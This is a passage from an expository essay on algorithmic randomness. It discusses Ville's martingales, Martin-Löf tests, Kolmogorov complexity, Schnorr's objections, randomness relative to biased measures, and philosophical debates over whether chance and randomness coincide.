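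A gambler starts with £1 and stakes £1 on heads at every toss, at even odds, stopping if the money runs out. On one of Ville's sequences it never runs out, because the gambler always has £1 plus the lead of ones over zeros, which is never negative. If the sequence also passes all computable selections, the gambler's fortune grows beyond any limit. If it did not, the lead would return to some values infinitely often, and one of these, say 5, would be the lowest. The lead would then fall to 4 only finitely often, so from some point on, every digit that followed a lead of exactly 5 would have to be a 1. The computable selection "bet whenever the lead is exactly 5" would therefore pick out only 1s from that point on, which contradicts the assumption that the sequence passes it.

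The gambler's winnings grow without bound even though the share of ones tends to 1/2. This is possible because the winnings grow more slowly than the number of tosses, so the average gain per bet goes to zero. Place selections miss this kind of regularity because a limiting frequency depends only on the average.

Ville also let the gambler vary the stakes, provided that no bet exceeds the money in hand. If m(x) is the capital after a string of results x, and x0 and x1 are the same string with one more digit, betting at even odds means that

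m(x) = [m(x0) + m(x1)] / 2.

The amount won on one result must equal the amount lost on the other. Ville called any such function m a *martingale* and proved that, for every probability-zero set of sequences, some nonnegative martingale grows without limit on every sequence in the set.

The basic idea behind the proof works for short strings too. The strings 101 and 111 are a quarter of all strings of three binary digits. A gambler can therefore turn £1 into £4 whenever one of them comes up, by staking everything on a 1 at the first toss, sitting out the second and staking everything on a 1 at the third. In general, a gambler can win more by betting on a rarer set.

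Neither Wald nor von Mises gave way. Wald complained that critics who had attacked the theory for excluding some sequences were now attacking it for excluding too few, and he doubted that every property of the long run matters as much as convergence of frequencies. Von Mises accepted the theorem but saw no reason to change his theory. His position was reasonable for a theory of frequencies, since the frequencies in Ville's sequences are all correct, but it is much less satisfactory as a defence of his definition of randomness. He had justified his condition by the failure of gambling systems, yet a very simple system makes money indefinitely on Ville's sequences.

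### Martin-Löf's tests

In 1966, Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who had studied with Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, took a different approach. He proposed that a sequence is random if it has every property that a fair coin's tosses have with probability one, rather than looking for one more property to require.

Taken literally, this fails for the same reason as von Mises's unrestricted selections. For any sequence x, a fair coin produces a sequence different from x with probability one, so "being different from x" is a required property that x lacks. No sequence is therefore random. Martin-Löf's remedy, which resembled Church's, was to count only the properties whose violation an algorithm can detect, to any desired level of significance. Informally, as Franklin and Porter (2021) put it in *Algorithmic Randomness*, a random sequence has no regularities that an idealised computer with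 unlimited time and memory could detect.

A *Martin-Löf test* is a program that produces a list of finite strings for each level n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The infinite sequences that begin with a string on the level-n list must have total probability at most 1/2^n under the fair-coin measure. A sequence fails the test if, for every n, it begins with some string on the level-n list. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if it passes every Martin-Löf test.

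Vitányi gives a simple example, a test for sequences with a 1 in every odd-numbered place. The lists begin as follows.

| Level | Strings listed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 101, 111 | 2/8 = 1/4 |
| 3 | 10101, 10111, 11101, 11111 | 4/32 = 1/8 |

At level n the program lists every string of length 2n − 1 with ones in the first n odd places. Each extra level fixes one more digit, which halves the probability, so the test meets the condition exactly. At every level, the test catches 101010..., 111111..., and any sequence with ones in the odd places and coin tosses in the even ones. The sequence 0111... is hardly random, but this test does not catch it even at level 1 because it starts with a 0, so another test has to catch it.

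The levels of a randomness test work like significance levels in statistics. A sequence of fair coin tosses has at most a 1/2 chance of failing the test at level 1, less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at level 10, and probability zero of failing at every level.

Ville's sequences, in which ones never fall behind zeros, fail a second test at every level. Each level lists all strings of a certain length with this property, and the length need only be great enough to make them sufficiently rare. Two digits are enough for level 1, ten for level 2 and 42 for level 3. Computable sequences also fail, each on a test of its own. The level-n list of that test contains only the first n digits of the sequence, a string with probability exactly 1/2^n.

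Each test rules out a set of probability zero and there are only countably many programs, so almost every sequence is Martin-Löf random. Martin-Löf also proved that a single *universal* test does the work of all the others. A program can run through all the tests, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and merge them. Its level-n list combines level n + 1 of the first test, level n + 2 of the second, level n + 3 of the third and so on. The probabilities add up to at most

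1/2^(n+1) + 1/2^(n+2) + 1/2^(n+3) + ... = 1/2^n,

which is just what the definition allows, and any sequence that fails one of the original tests fails the merged one.

These definitions do not refer to how a sequence arose, but they use the fair-coin measure to determine which sets are small. Landsman (2023), in *Typical = random*, stresses this dependence and concludes that randomness presupposes a probability measure. That is right about the mathematics, but it does not follow that randomness presupposes physical chance. The measure is used here to compare the sizes of sets of sequences, much as one might measure lengths along a line, and this use does not depend on any coin ever having been tossed.

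### Strings with no short description

Martin-Löf's definition applies only to infinite sequences, but every recorded sequence is finite. In 1965, Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of a finite string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Ray Solomonoff had published a similar idea in 1964, and Gregory Chaitin arrived at one independently.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written C(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity, because a program need only contain the instruction to print a 1 repeatedly and the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits in binary. The first 10,000 binary digits of π look much more disorderly, but they also have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. On this approach, a string is random if no program much shorter than the string will print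 it.

Most strings are random in this sense, and the proof is only a matter of counting. How many strings of n digits have a program at least k bits shorter than themselves? Such a program has at most n − k bits. There is one program of length 0 (the empty one), and there are at most two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, which makes a total of at most

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1.

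Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−k+1) strings can have a program that short. There are 2^n strings of n digits altogether. The fraction that can be shortened by k bits or more is therefore less than

2^(n−k+1) / 2^n = 1/2^(k−1).

Fewer than one in 512 binary strings of a given length (about 0.2 per cent) can be shortened by 10 bits or more, and fewer than 2 in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. These limits are the same whether the strings have a hundred digits or a billion. Because a fair coin is equally likely to produce any string of a given length, the same limits apply to the probability that its tosses produce a string that can be shortened by that much.

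For finite strings, randomness comes in degrees. A string that can be shortened by 3 bits is not unusual and one that can be shortened by 300 is extremely unusual, but no natural cutoff lies between them. The degrees correspond to levels of significance. Martin-Löf also defined tests for finite strings and showed that the number of bits by which a string can be shortened (given its length) is, to within a constant, the level at which the universal test rejects it.

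### Why the two definitions coincide

Martin-Löf discovered that, for any fixed number of bits, every infinite sequence has an initial segment that can be shortened by more than that number. This rules out a natural definition that Kolmogorov hoped to use, under which an infinite sequence is random if none of its initial segments can be shortened by more than some fixed number of bits.

Even in the most disorderly sequence, the complexity of initial segments falls below their length infinitely often, and by growing amounts, because a string's length itself carries information. Suppose a sequence begins with 101. Putting a 1 in front gives 1101, which is 13 in binary, so consider the first 13 digits of the sequence. A program for printing them can leave out the first three and contain only the other ten. It counts those ten digits, calculates that the full string must have 13, writes 13 in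 binary as 1101, and drops the leading 1 to recover 101. (In some cases the count fits two lengths, and one extra bit settles which is meant.) The same method works for longer and longer initial segments of any sequence, and it saves roughly log₂ n digits out of n.

The trick depends on the computer's being able to tell where the program ends, information that is not in the program's own digits. The cure is to use *prefix-free* programs, which have to mark their own ends. No such program is the beginning of another, just as no complete telephone number is the beginning of a different one. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest prefix-free program for x. It is usually a little greater than C(x), since a program needs some extra bits to show where it stops. With this change, Kolmogorov's idea works, and it gives exactly Martin-Löf's definition:

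An infinite binary sequence passes every Martin-Löf test precisely when, for some fixed number c, no prefix-free program shorter than n − c bits prints its first n digits, whatever n is.

Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr proved theorems of this kind in 1973, using slightly different measures of complexity. Chaitin stated the version above in 1975 and attributed it to Schnorr.

Half of the proof is short. When a computer reads the results of coin tosses until they form a complete program, any particular program of length L turns up with probability 1/2^L. No program begins another, so the computer can read at most one of them, and the sum of 1/2^L over all programs is therefore at most 1. We can then define a test that lists, at level k, every string that has a prefix-free program at least k bits shorter than the string. A computer can compile these lists by running all programs in parallel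 and recording their outputs. If the shortest program for a listed string has length L, the string has at least L + k digits, so its probability is at most 1/2^k times 1/2^L. These probabilities add up to at most 1/2^k over the whole list, as the definition of a Martin-Löf test requires. A random sequence therefore passes the test, so for some k none of its initial segments can be shortened by k bits.

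Conversely, a sequence that fails some test can be compressed. If a sequence has ones in all the odd places, for example, a program needs to contain only the digits in the even places. Other tests require a less obvious program, but it works for the same reason, which is that the strings listed at a high level have a small total probability, leaving room to give them short codes.

Schnorr found an equivalent definition of Martin-Löf randomness using martingales. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if no martingale grows without limit on it, counting only martingales whose values a program can approximate by producing better and better underestimates.

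### What the complexity of a string cannot settle

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, we could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than a million bits. This second program would be perhaps a few thousand bits long, but it would print a string that no program of under a million bits can print. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, trace the idea to a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to an Oxford librarian, G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words" has ten words and appears to define that integer. Restricting definitions to programs removes the paradox and leaves a proof that complexity is uncomputable.

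We can sometimes show that a string is not random by finding a short program that produces it, but repeated failure to find one does not show that none exists. An ordinary file compressor would barely compress the digits of π, even though a short program can generate them. Running every program shorter than the string would not settle the matter either, because no general procedure can determine which of them will eventually stop.

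Complexity also depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem*, which Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Chaitin all proved in some form, limits how much this matters. If a program prints a string in one language, we can print the same string in another by attaching the program to an interpreter for the first language. The interpreter has a fixed length, so the complexities of any string in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, however long the string is. This constant does not affect which infinite sequences count as random.

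For short strings, the choice of programming language can determine which string counts as simpler. Kolmogorov thought that reasonable languages would give complexity estimates that agree to within hundreds of bits. That is good enough for his example, the text of *War and Peace*, but not for 100 coin tosses, where the whole string is only 100 bits long. One could even design a language with a one-bit command for printing a particular jumble of 100 heads and tails, and in that language the jumble would be simpler than 100 heads. Bienvenu and colleagues say that the complexity of one particular string, taken by itself, has no meaning or use.

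This seems slightly too strong. The counting bound holds in every language, so if we choose a language before seeing the results, fewer than one string in 512 will have a description in it that is at least 10 bits shorter than the string. The bound does not apply if we choose the language afterwards to suit the string. Still, Hellman's worry that order is relative to a scheme of classification is a serious one for short strings, and there is something conventional about calling one run of 100 tosses orderly and another disorderly. Almost everyone would agree about which is which, but the theorem does not explain why.

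Infinite sequences avoid the problem, but whether one is Martin-Löf random does not depend on any finite part of it. A random sequence stays random if we replace its first million digits with zeros, so nobody could learn anything about whether a sequence is random from its first million digits alone.

### Is there one correct definition?

Tests, compression and betting are quite different ideas, yet they single out the same sequences. Similarly, in the 1930s, several unrelated attempts to define what an algorithm can calculate all gave the same class of functions. Most logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, that this class is what people had always meant by "calculable". In 1993 Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a counterpart for randomness, the *Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis*, that Martin-Löf randomness is what people intuitively mean by a random sequence. *Randomness* (2015), a paper on quantum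 and classical randomness, notes that such a thesis cannot be proved or refuted mathematically, and that many specialists in the foundations of randomness regard the problem as solved.

Schnorr, whose theorems supply much of the evidence for the thesis, did not think that Martin-Löf's definition was the right one. He thought it gave the gambler too much freedom. The martingales that correspond to Martin-Löf randomness need only be approximable from below. A program can keep raising its estimate of the gambler's capital, but it never shows how far the estimate is from the true value, so a gambler trying to follow the strategy would be unable to work out how much to stake. If we allow only martingales whose values a program can calculate to any desired accuracy, we get a larger class of sequences, now called *computably random*, and Schnorr proved that some of them are not Martin-Löf random.

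Schnorr proposed a similar restriction on tests. In a Martin-Löf test, the strings listed at level n have a total probability of at most 1/2^n, but the exact total may not be computable, because the program that lists them might always add another string. He required the total to be computable. A sequence that passes every test of this stricter kind is *Schnorr random*. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is Schnorr random, because there are fewer tests to pass, but not every Schnorr random sequence is Martin-Löf random.

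The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two reasons for preferring Martin-Löf's definition to Schnorr's. The first is that researchers found a definition of Schnorr randomness in terms of compression only decades later, and it is less intuitive than Kolmogorov's. This shows only that Martin-Löf's definition is more elegant. The second is that some Schnorr random sequences fail a Martin-Löf test, which might seem reason enough to deny that they are random. This reason is weaker, because Schnorr denied that those tests were legitimate. His complaint, which has not really been answered, was that Church had excluded gambling systems that nobody could use and Martin-Löf had let some of them back in.

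One can also argue that Martin-Löf's definition is too broad. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a computer which reads coin tosses as a prefix-free program will eventually stop. It has a definite value, and its binary digits form a Martin-Löf random sequence. The proof uses the fact that anyone who had the first n digits could determine, given enough time, which programs of up to n bits ever stop, and could then find a string too complex for any of those programs to print. But it is a little odd to call a sequence random when one sentence defines it exactly. Those who find this unacceptable can adopt *2-randomness*, whose tests may also use information about which programs stop. Ω fails one of these tests. Vitányi raises a related doubt about physics, asking why mathematical notions of computability should apply to sequences that come from quantum phenomena.

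*An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) lists six definitions from a larger hierarchy and treats Martin-Löf's as central because many properties of the sequences it picks out match our intuitions about randomness. This claim is more modest than Delahaye's and easier to defend.

Christopher Porter, in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), attacks the thesis more directly, with an argument from calculus. We can read an infinite sequence of ones and zeros as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. By a classical theorem, a function that never decreases has a well-defined slope at almost every number. The numbers at which every computable function of this kind has a slope are exactly the computably random ones. A function of bounded variation may go down as well as up, as long as its total movement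 is finite. The numbers at which every computable function of bounded variation has a slope are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones. Other classes of functions correspond to other definitions, including Schnorr's. Porter sees no reason to think that one of these classes is more natural than the rest.

Ordinary people who call a sequence random are thinking about neither slopes nor prefix-free programs, so what they have in mind does not favor the thesis. The main evidence for the thesis was that several technical ideas converge on one class of sequences, but Porter has shown that other, equally respectable ideas converge on different classes. With the Church–Turing thesis, every serious proposal gave the same answer. Porter concludes that we should stop asking which definition captures the intuitive conception of randomness and instead ask how well each one captures what is typical for some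 mathematical purpose.

The encyclopedia responds that the choice hardly matters for philosophy, since Martin-Löf randomness agrees with any plausible rival on almost all sequences. But this agreement is not enough, because normality also holds for almost all sequences, and so agrees with Martin-Löf randomness on almost all of them, yet it admits Champernowne's sequence. A definition's treatment of the exceptions matters, and the serious candidates agree on the ones that caused trouble. The tests described above for Ville's sequences and for computable ones have totals that can be calculated, so they satisfy Schnorr's stricter rule as well as Martin-Löf's. The sequence 010101..., Champernowne's sequence and Ville's sequences therefore fail by both standards.

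## Biased and dependent outcomes

Martin-Löf and Kolmogorov both took the fair coin as their standard, but in most chance processes some results are more likely than others, or each result affects the next. The records of these processes are less irregular than a record of fair tosses, even when chance alone produces every digit. Whether we should still call these records random depends on whether we can define outcome randomness without first assuming a probability.

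### Two compressible records

Suppose someone rolls two fair dice 10,000 times, writing 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. The record will contain about 278 ones. A program can reproduce the record from a list of their positions. Each position is a number up to 10,000, which takes 14 bits, so the list takes about 3,900 bits, well under half of the record's 10,000 bits.

A better method is to number all the 10,000-digit strings with exactly 278 ones and give only the record's number in that list. There are about 2^1,827 such strings, so this takes about 1,827 bits, plus a few more to state how many ones there are.

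No method does much better on average. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, a result with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. A double six carries log₂ 36, or about 5.17 bits, and any other roll carries only about 0.04. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is

(1/36) × 5.17 + (35/36) × 0.04 ≈ 0.18 bits per roll,

or roughly 1,830 bits for 10,000 rolls. As Landsman explains, Shannon proved that no prefix-free code can have an average length below this kind of figure, and that the best code exceeds it by at most one bit.

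In the second example, a machine has two states, 0 and 1. At each step it stays in its present state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. This is a *Markov chain*, a process in which the chances of the next outcome depend only on the latest one. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the weather as a real case.) The process has no bias, since zeros and ones each make up half the digits in the long run. But nine-tenths of the ones come just before another 1, so the pair 11 makes up 45 per cent of all neighbouring pairs, compared with 25 per cent in a normal sequence.

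To compress this record, we can keep the first digit and then write 1 for each switch and 0 for each repeat. The new record contains all the information in the old one, but its digits are independent and only a tenth of them are ones. By the same calculation as for the dice, it carries about 0.47 bits per step.

| | Share of ones | Share of pairs that are 11 | Bits per outcome | Bits for 10,000 outcomes |
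|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair coin** | 50% | 25% | 1 | 10,000 |
| **Double six** | 2.8% | 0.08% | 0.18 | 1,830 |
| **Repeating chain** | 50% | 45% | 0.47 | 4,690 |

Von Mises's original definition allows for bias but not dependence. It requires the frequency of ones to be the same in every subsequence that a place selection picks out, but that frequency need not be 1/2. The double-six record can meet this condition with a frequency of 1/36. The chain can't, because a gambler who bets only after a 1 will see ones 90 per cent of the time.

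### Randomness relative to a measure

Porter (2015), in *Trivial measures are not so trivial*, notes that von Mises, Ville and Church all defined biased random sequences, but that the first generally accepted definition came in the final section of Martin-Löf's 1966 paper. Martin-Löf's definition covered independent trials of any fixed bias, and Levin, Schnorr and others extended the idea to dependent trials.

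Let λ be a probability measure on infinite binary sequences, and let λ(x) be the probability it gives to the sequences that begin with the string x. The measure is *computable* if a program can calculate each λ(x) as accurately as we like. To adapt Martin-Löf's tests, we need only require that the strings listed at level n have a total λ-probability of at most 1/2^n, where before we used the fair-coin measure. Levin and Peter Gács proved that the result agrees with a definition in terms of complexity:

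An infinite sequence is random relative to a computable measure λ if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every n, its first n digits x have K(x) ≥ −log₂ λ(x) − c.

Under the fair-coin measure, λ(x) is 1/2^n and −log₂ λ(x) is n, which recovers the earlier definition. In general, −log₂ λ(x) is about the number of bits that someone who knew λ would need to encode x, using short codes for probable strings and long codes for improbable ones. A sequence is random relative to λ if no program does substantially better than this. It may be very compressible, provided λ accounts for all the compression.

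We can illustrate this by loosely applying the double-six measure to strings of 10,000 digits. For a typical record of the dice, −log₂ λ(x) is about 1,830, and no program much shorter than that will print the record, so it passes. A string of 10,000 zeros is the most probable record, with a value of about 406, but a far shorter program prints it, so it fails. A typical run of fair coin tosses also fails. Its value is around 26,000, because it contains about 5,000 ones and each is improbable for the dice, but a program of little more than 10,000 bits can print it by listing its digits.

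Choosing a measure also means choosing betting odds. At even odds, a gambler who always bets against a double six soon gets rich. At fair odds, a successful £35 bet wins only £1, and a double six loses the £35. Being random relative to λ means, roughly, that no gambling system makes unlimited money at the odds given by λ.

Many results about fair random sequences also hold for biased ones. DeLapo (2020), in *Bernoulli Randomness and Biased Normality*, proves that a sequence random relative to independent trials with a given bias is normal in a biased sense, meaning that each block of digits has the frequency the bias predicts. Two double sixes in a row, for example, have frequency 1/1,296. As in the fair case, correct block frequencies do not guarantee randomness. Suppose we write out the whole numbers in base 36, as Champernowne did in base 10, and then replace one of the 36 digits with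 1 and all the others with 0. The resulting sequence has the right frequency for every block, but anyone can calculate it in advance.

### Earman's distinction

A record of double sixes is therefore random in one sense but not in another. Earman's distinction between disorder and randomness fits this case. Disorder is intrinsic to a sequence, so we look for it in the digits alone, "caring nothing for genesis". Randomness in his sense depends on how well the digits reflect the chances in the process that produced them. He thought the two were only loosely connected.

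A record can be disorderly without reflecting its source well, or the reverse. The double-six record reflects its source well but has little disorder. A coin with a 2/3 chance of heads could, by a fluke, produce a jumble with equal numbers of heads and tails. That jumble would be as disorderly as any record of fair tosses, but it would misrepresent the coin's bias.

Eagle, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on chance and randomness, accepts the division but thinks that disorder better deserves the name "randomness". One of his reasons is that a biased record is more orderly than an unbiased one. The stronger the bias, the odder it sounds to call the results random. He points out that people are not perfectly predictable, but it would be wrong to say that they act randomly. He also objects that we get a notion of disorder for biased sequences only by ignoring compression methods that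 work on them.

The first point is persuasive, but the complaint is not quite fair. People who use the definition take the 1,830 bits to which the double-six record compresses as the standard the record has to meet. The definition measures how much order remains after we allow for the bias, which is a legitimate quantity, even if "disorder" is a poor name for it.

Eagle's more serious objection is that defining randomness relative to a measure makes it depend on the process again. A coin's bias is a contingent fact that we have to discover by experience. If we need to know the chances before we can say whether a sequence is random, we can't use its randomness as a reason to believe that chance produced it.

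Landsman replies that the original definition needs a measure too. Comparing the complexity of a string with its length n is the same as comparing it with −log₂(1/2^n), where 1/2^n is the string's probability under the fair-coin measure. He adds that even counting digits involves an assumption, since it gives 0 and 1 the same length. Dekkers and Landsman conclude that no assumption of algorithmic randomness "stands alone", and that every attempt to define an absolute concept has failed.

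Eagle grants that the fair-coin measure is itself a probability measure but argues that it is special because it comes from a symmetry of the sequences themselves. Suppose exchanging 0 and 1 at any single place must leave all probabilities unchanged. Such exchanges can turn any string of n digits into any other, so each of the 2^n strings must have probability 1/2^n. Only the fair-coin measure has this symmetry, and we can find it without knowing anything about coins.

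This is a good answer to Landsman about strings of symbols, but a weaker one about whether the *events* were disorderly. Disorder is intrinsic to a record, as Earman said, but the same events can be recorded in many ways, and the symmetry depends on which we choose. If we give each of the 36 possible rolls of two dice its own symbol, the record has no bias and carries the full 5.17 bits per roll. If we write only 1 for a double six and 0 for the rest, the same rolls produce an orderly record.

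### The triviality objection

The encyclopedia raises a further worry about relative randomness. If every sequence is random relative to some measure, then we learn nothing about a particular sequence from the fact that it is random relative to some measure.

For example, the sequence 111... is random relative to the measure that gives it probability 1 and everything else probability 0. Under this measure, every initial segment of 111... has probability 1. Since −log₂ 1 is 0 and no program has a negative length, the sequence meets the definition. Similarly, 101010... is random relative to a measure on which the digits are certain to alternate. Von Mises accepted the first result. He thought that if a trial is certain to give 1, a random sequence of its results is an unbroken row of ones. But few people would call the digits of π random just because a machine was certain to print them.

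An obvious repair is to disallow measures that give positive probability to the sequence in question. In *Measures and their random reals*, Reimann and Slaman (2008) showed that a sequence that a program can print is then never random, which rules out 111..., 101010... and π, but every other sequence is still random relative to some allowed measure. A stricter repair is to disallow measures that give positive probability to *any* single sequence. This hardly helps, because according to *Effective Randomness for Continuous Measures* (2018), all but countably many sequences are still random relative to some allowed measure.

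The measures in these theorems need not be computable, but the definition above requires a computable one, and some sequences are not random relative to any computable measure. For any computable λ, we can construct a test whose level-n list contains a continuation of every finite string, each so improbable that their total probability is at most 1/2^n. Every string has continuations as improbable as we like, because the number of possible continuations doubles with each extra digit. Any finite beginning can therefore be extended to match an entry on the list. Since there are only countably many computable measures, we can build a sequence in stages that fails such a test at every level for each measure.

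If we require the measure to be computable and to give the sequence probability zero, we exclude both these artificial sequences and all the computable ones. The objection in its literal form then fails, but relative randomness is still easy to achieve. A sequence with ones in all the odd places and coin tosses in the even ones qualifies, since a computable measure describes exactly this arrangement.

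With real data, which are always finite, we risk choosing the measure afterwards to suit the record. Any jumble of 10,000 digits is certain according to *some* measure. But describing that measure normally requires listing the jumble, which takes about 10,000 bits, whereas "independent trials with probability 1/36" takes very few. We can avoid the problem by counting the length of the measure's description against it, or by choosing the measure before looking at the data.

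### Where the measure comes from

Scientists seldom lack a measure, because a probabilistic hypothesis supplies one. Dekkers and Landsman use relative randomness in this way to study how gases settle into equilibrium. One of their models is the Kac ring. Particles, each black or white, sit around a ring, and some of the gaps between them carry markers. At each step every particle moves one place along and changes colour if it passes a marker. Suppose that each particle starts white with probability α and each gap has a marker with probability β, all independently. If the starting arrangement is random relative to this measure, then in an infinite version of the model the share of white particles after t steps is exactly

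1/2 + (α − 1/2)(1 − 2β)^t.

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the share falls from 90 per cent to 82 per cent after one step and to about 54 per cent after ten. The bias is essential, because if the colours were random by the fair-coin standard, half the particles would be white at the start and at every later step, and there would be no approach to equilibrium to explain.

We also don't always have to know the measure beforehand. Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures*, discuss tests for whether a sequence looks like independent tosses of some coin, without specifying the coin's bias. In such tosses, all arrangements of a given number of ones are equally probable, whatever the bias, so we can look for patterns in the arrangement without knowing the bias. A sequence passes every test of this kind if and only if it is random relative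 to independent trials with some particular bias, and that bias is the limiting frequency of ones in the sequence.

This largely answers Eagle's objection that the chances must come first, since here we can work out the bias from the record of outcomes. But we still have to assume that the trials are independent and identically distributed. The repeating chain fails these tests even though its frequencies are balanced. We would have to start from a wider class of measures to accommodate it, one that allows each outcome to depend on the previous one.

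It seems best to keep "outcome randomness" for disorder, which we can look for in a record without any hypothesis about its source, and to say "random relative to λ" when we mean fit with a hypothesis. The choice affects several arguments, including the claim that chance and randomness always go together. If randomness means disorder, the dice and the chain are counterexamples to that claim. If it means fit with a hypothesis, they are not, but the claim is nearly empty unless something independent fixes the measure.

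Anyone who wants to explain what chances *are* in terms of random sequences faces a harder choice. A definition that takes the chances as input makes the explanation circular. The fair-coin definition avoids this, but then a biased process can involve chance only if its unequal chances are built up from equally likely cases. Eagle observes that this amounts to the classical theory of probability, which Laplace held. It works for a double six, which is one of 36 equally likely cases, but a bent coin has no such cases to count. Someone who is only testing a hypothesis avoids this problem, because the hypothesis states the probabilities and they need only check whether the data fit.

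## When process and outcome come apart

Many people treat "random" and "by chance" as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an evolution textbook that uses "chance, or randomness" for a single idea. On this view, something is random if and only if it happens by chance. This is trivially true of process randomness under the most common definition, so the view is only interesting if "random" describes outcomes. Biased and dependent processes count against it, because chance alone can make their records orderly. It might still hold for fair and independent trials, and a disorderly record might still always come from chance.

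### A more careful version

Only a sequence can lack a pattern, but a single toss can happen by chance without belonging to a random sequence. Suppose people toss a coin only a few times before losing it, and it lands heads every time. Each result happened by chance, yet the only sequence it belongs to is a short row of heads. This example counts against the simplest way to connect chance with lack of pattern, which is to say that an outcome happens by chance if and only if it belongs to a random sequence of outcomes.

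Eagle therefore considers what further tosses would have produced. His refined thesis, slightly reworded, is this:

An outcome happens by chance if and only if enough repetitions of the trial that produced it, under the same conditions, would give a random sequence that includes it.

Eagle tests this version and rejects it. It has some appeal because fair coins do produce disorderly records when tossed often enough, and because it would explain why such records seem to be a sign of chance.

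One doubt concerns the word "would". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to a similar use of imaginary tosses because there is no telling how a coin would have landed on a toss that never took place: "That's what probability is all about." Eagle sets this doubt aside to look at objections specific to randomness, although he allows that it may be the most serious of all.

### All heads

A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, although the probability of this is zero. If each toss lands heads by chance, then the whole run is also due to chance, even though the resulting sequence, 111... (writing 1 for heads), is about as far from random as a sequence can be.

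A defender can reply that the thesis is about what *would* happen, not what could. If someone tossed a fair coin for ever, it would land heads about half the time. On the standard theory of such statements, due to Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, this is true if the coin lands heads about half the time in the possible worlds most similar to ours where someone tosses it for ever. The defender claims that the all-heads worlds are not among the most similar.

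Whatever has some chance of happening is possible, so there is a possible world with our laws and our exact history up to the first toss in which the coin then lands heads every time. In those respects, that world is as similar to ours as one where the coin produces a particular irregular sequence of heads and tails. Lewis argued that some outcomes are remarkable as well as improbable, such as a monkey typing *Hamlet*. He called these "quasi-miracles" and held that worlds containing them are less similar to ours.

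The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness* suggest a way to measure this with Kolmogorov complexity. If C(x) is the complexity of a string x of n digits, its orderliness is 1/2^C(x) and its probability under a fair coin is 1/2^n. Dividing the first by the second gives

2^(n − C(x)),

so a string becomes twice as remarkable with every bit by which we can shorten it. This is a neat definition, but it does little for the refined thesis. If we count worlds as remote *because* their sequences are compressible, then of course the nearby worlds contain incompressible ones.

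The reply also fails if the tossing actually takes place. In a world where someone tosses a fair coin forever and gets only heads, the result that tossing it forever would produce is the actual result, which is all heads.

Philosophers who think that the overall pattern of events fixes the chances can deny that a fair coin could always land heads. They can say that, in a world where the coin always lands heads, the chance of heads is close to 1, so the coin was never fair. But this reply doesn't extend to a finite run, because a thousand unusual results from one coin need not change its chances if everything else in the world, such as the coin's symmetry and the record of all other coins, still supports 1/2.

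### Seven hundred heads

Eagle gives the finite example of a run of 1,000 tosses with more than 700 heads. Such a run is compressible, so it is not random, but he says it could "quite easily" come about by chance.

A fair coin can land heads more than 700 times in 1,000 tosses, but the probability is about 3.8 × 10^-38. If someone had completed a billion runs of 1,000 tosses every second since the Big Bang, the probability that at least one run had more than 700 heads would be about 1 in 60 billion.

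Less extreme runs are more probable but harder to compress. We can describe a run by giving its number of heads, which takes 10 bits, and then its place in a numbered list of all the runs with that many heads. The table shows how many bits this description takes for three runs, leaving out the program's instructions, which have a fixed length.

| Heads in 1,000 tosses | Probability of at least this many | Bits to describe such a run |
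|---|---|---|
| 550 | about 1 in 1,150 | 998 |
| 600 | about 1 in 7 billion | 976 |
| 701 | about 1 in 3 × 10^37 | 885 |

A run with 550 heads occasionally occurs, but this method saves only two bits on it, so the run is hardly orderly. Runs on which the method saves many bits are extremely improbable.

The same trade-off holds for every kind of pattern. By the counting argument for Kolmogorov complexity, fewer than one string in 2^(k−1) can be shortened by k bits or more. A fair coin therefore has less than a 1 in 10^29 chance of producing a record that can be shortened by 100 bits, whether because of a surplus of heads, a repeating block or a match with the digits of π. A different example would not help Eagle, because a fair coin is very unlikely to produce any clearly compressible run.

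His conclusion still holds, because a single possible exception refutes an "if and only if" claim. But exceptions this rare would not stop anyone from relying on the thesis in practice.

### A seed chosen by chance

A chance process can also produce a non-random record every time. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 256 times and gives the results, called the *seed*, to a *pseudorandom generator*, a fast program that stretches the seed to a million digits by fixed rules. All 2^256 possible seeds, or about 10^77, are equally probable.

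Chance determines which million binary digits the generator produces, but the digits are far from random because a much shorter program can print them. That program needs to contain only the 256-bit seed and the generator's rules. Even if the rules take up 10,000 bits, the program is about a hundredth as long as its output. A million tosses of a fair coin would match one of the generator's possible outputs with probability at most 2^256/2^1,000,000, or 1/2^999,744.

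Nobody could tell by examining the digits that they came from a good generator rather than from coin tosses. In *Surveys on Pseudorandomness and Computational Indistinguishability*, Goldreich calls a distribution pseudorandom if no efficient procedure can tell it apart from the uniform distribution, which here means a million fair tosses. "Efficient" normally means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. To test a generator, we give the procedure either an output from a fresh seed or a string of real coin tosses, and see how often it classifies the string as generated in each case. If the two rates are practically the same for every efficient procedure, the generator's output is pseudorandom.

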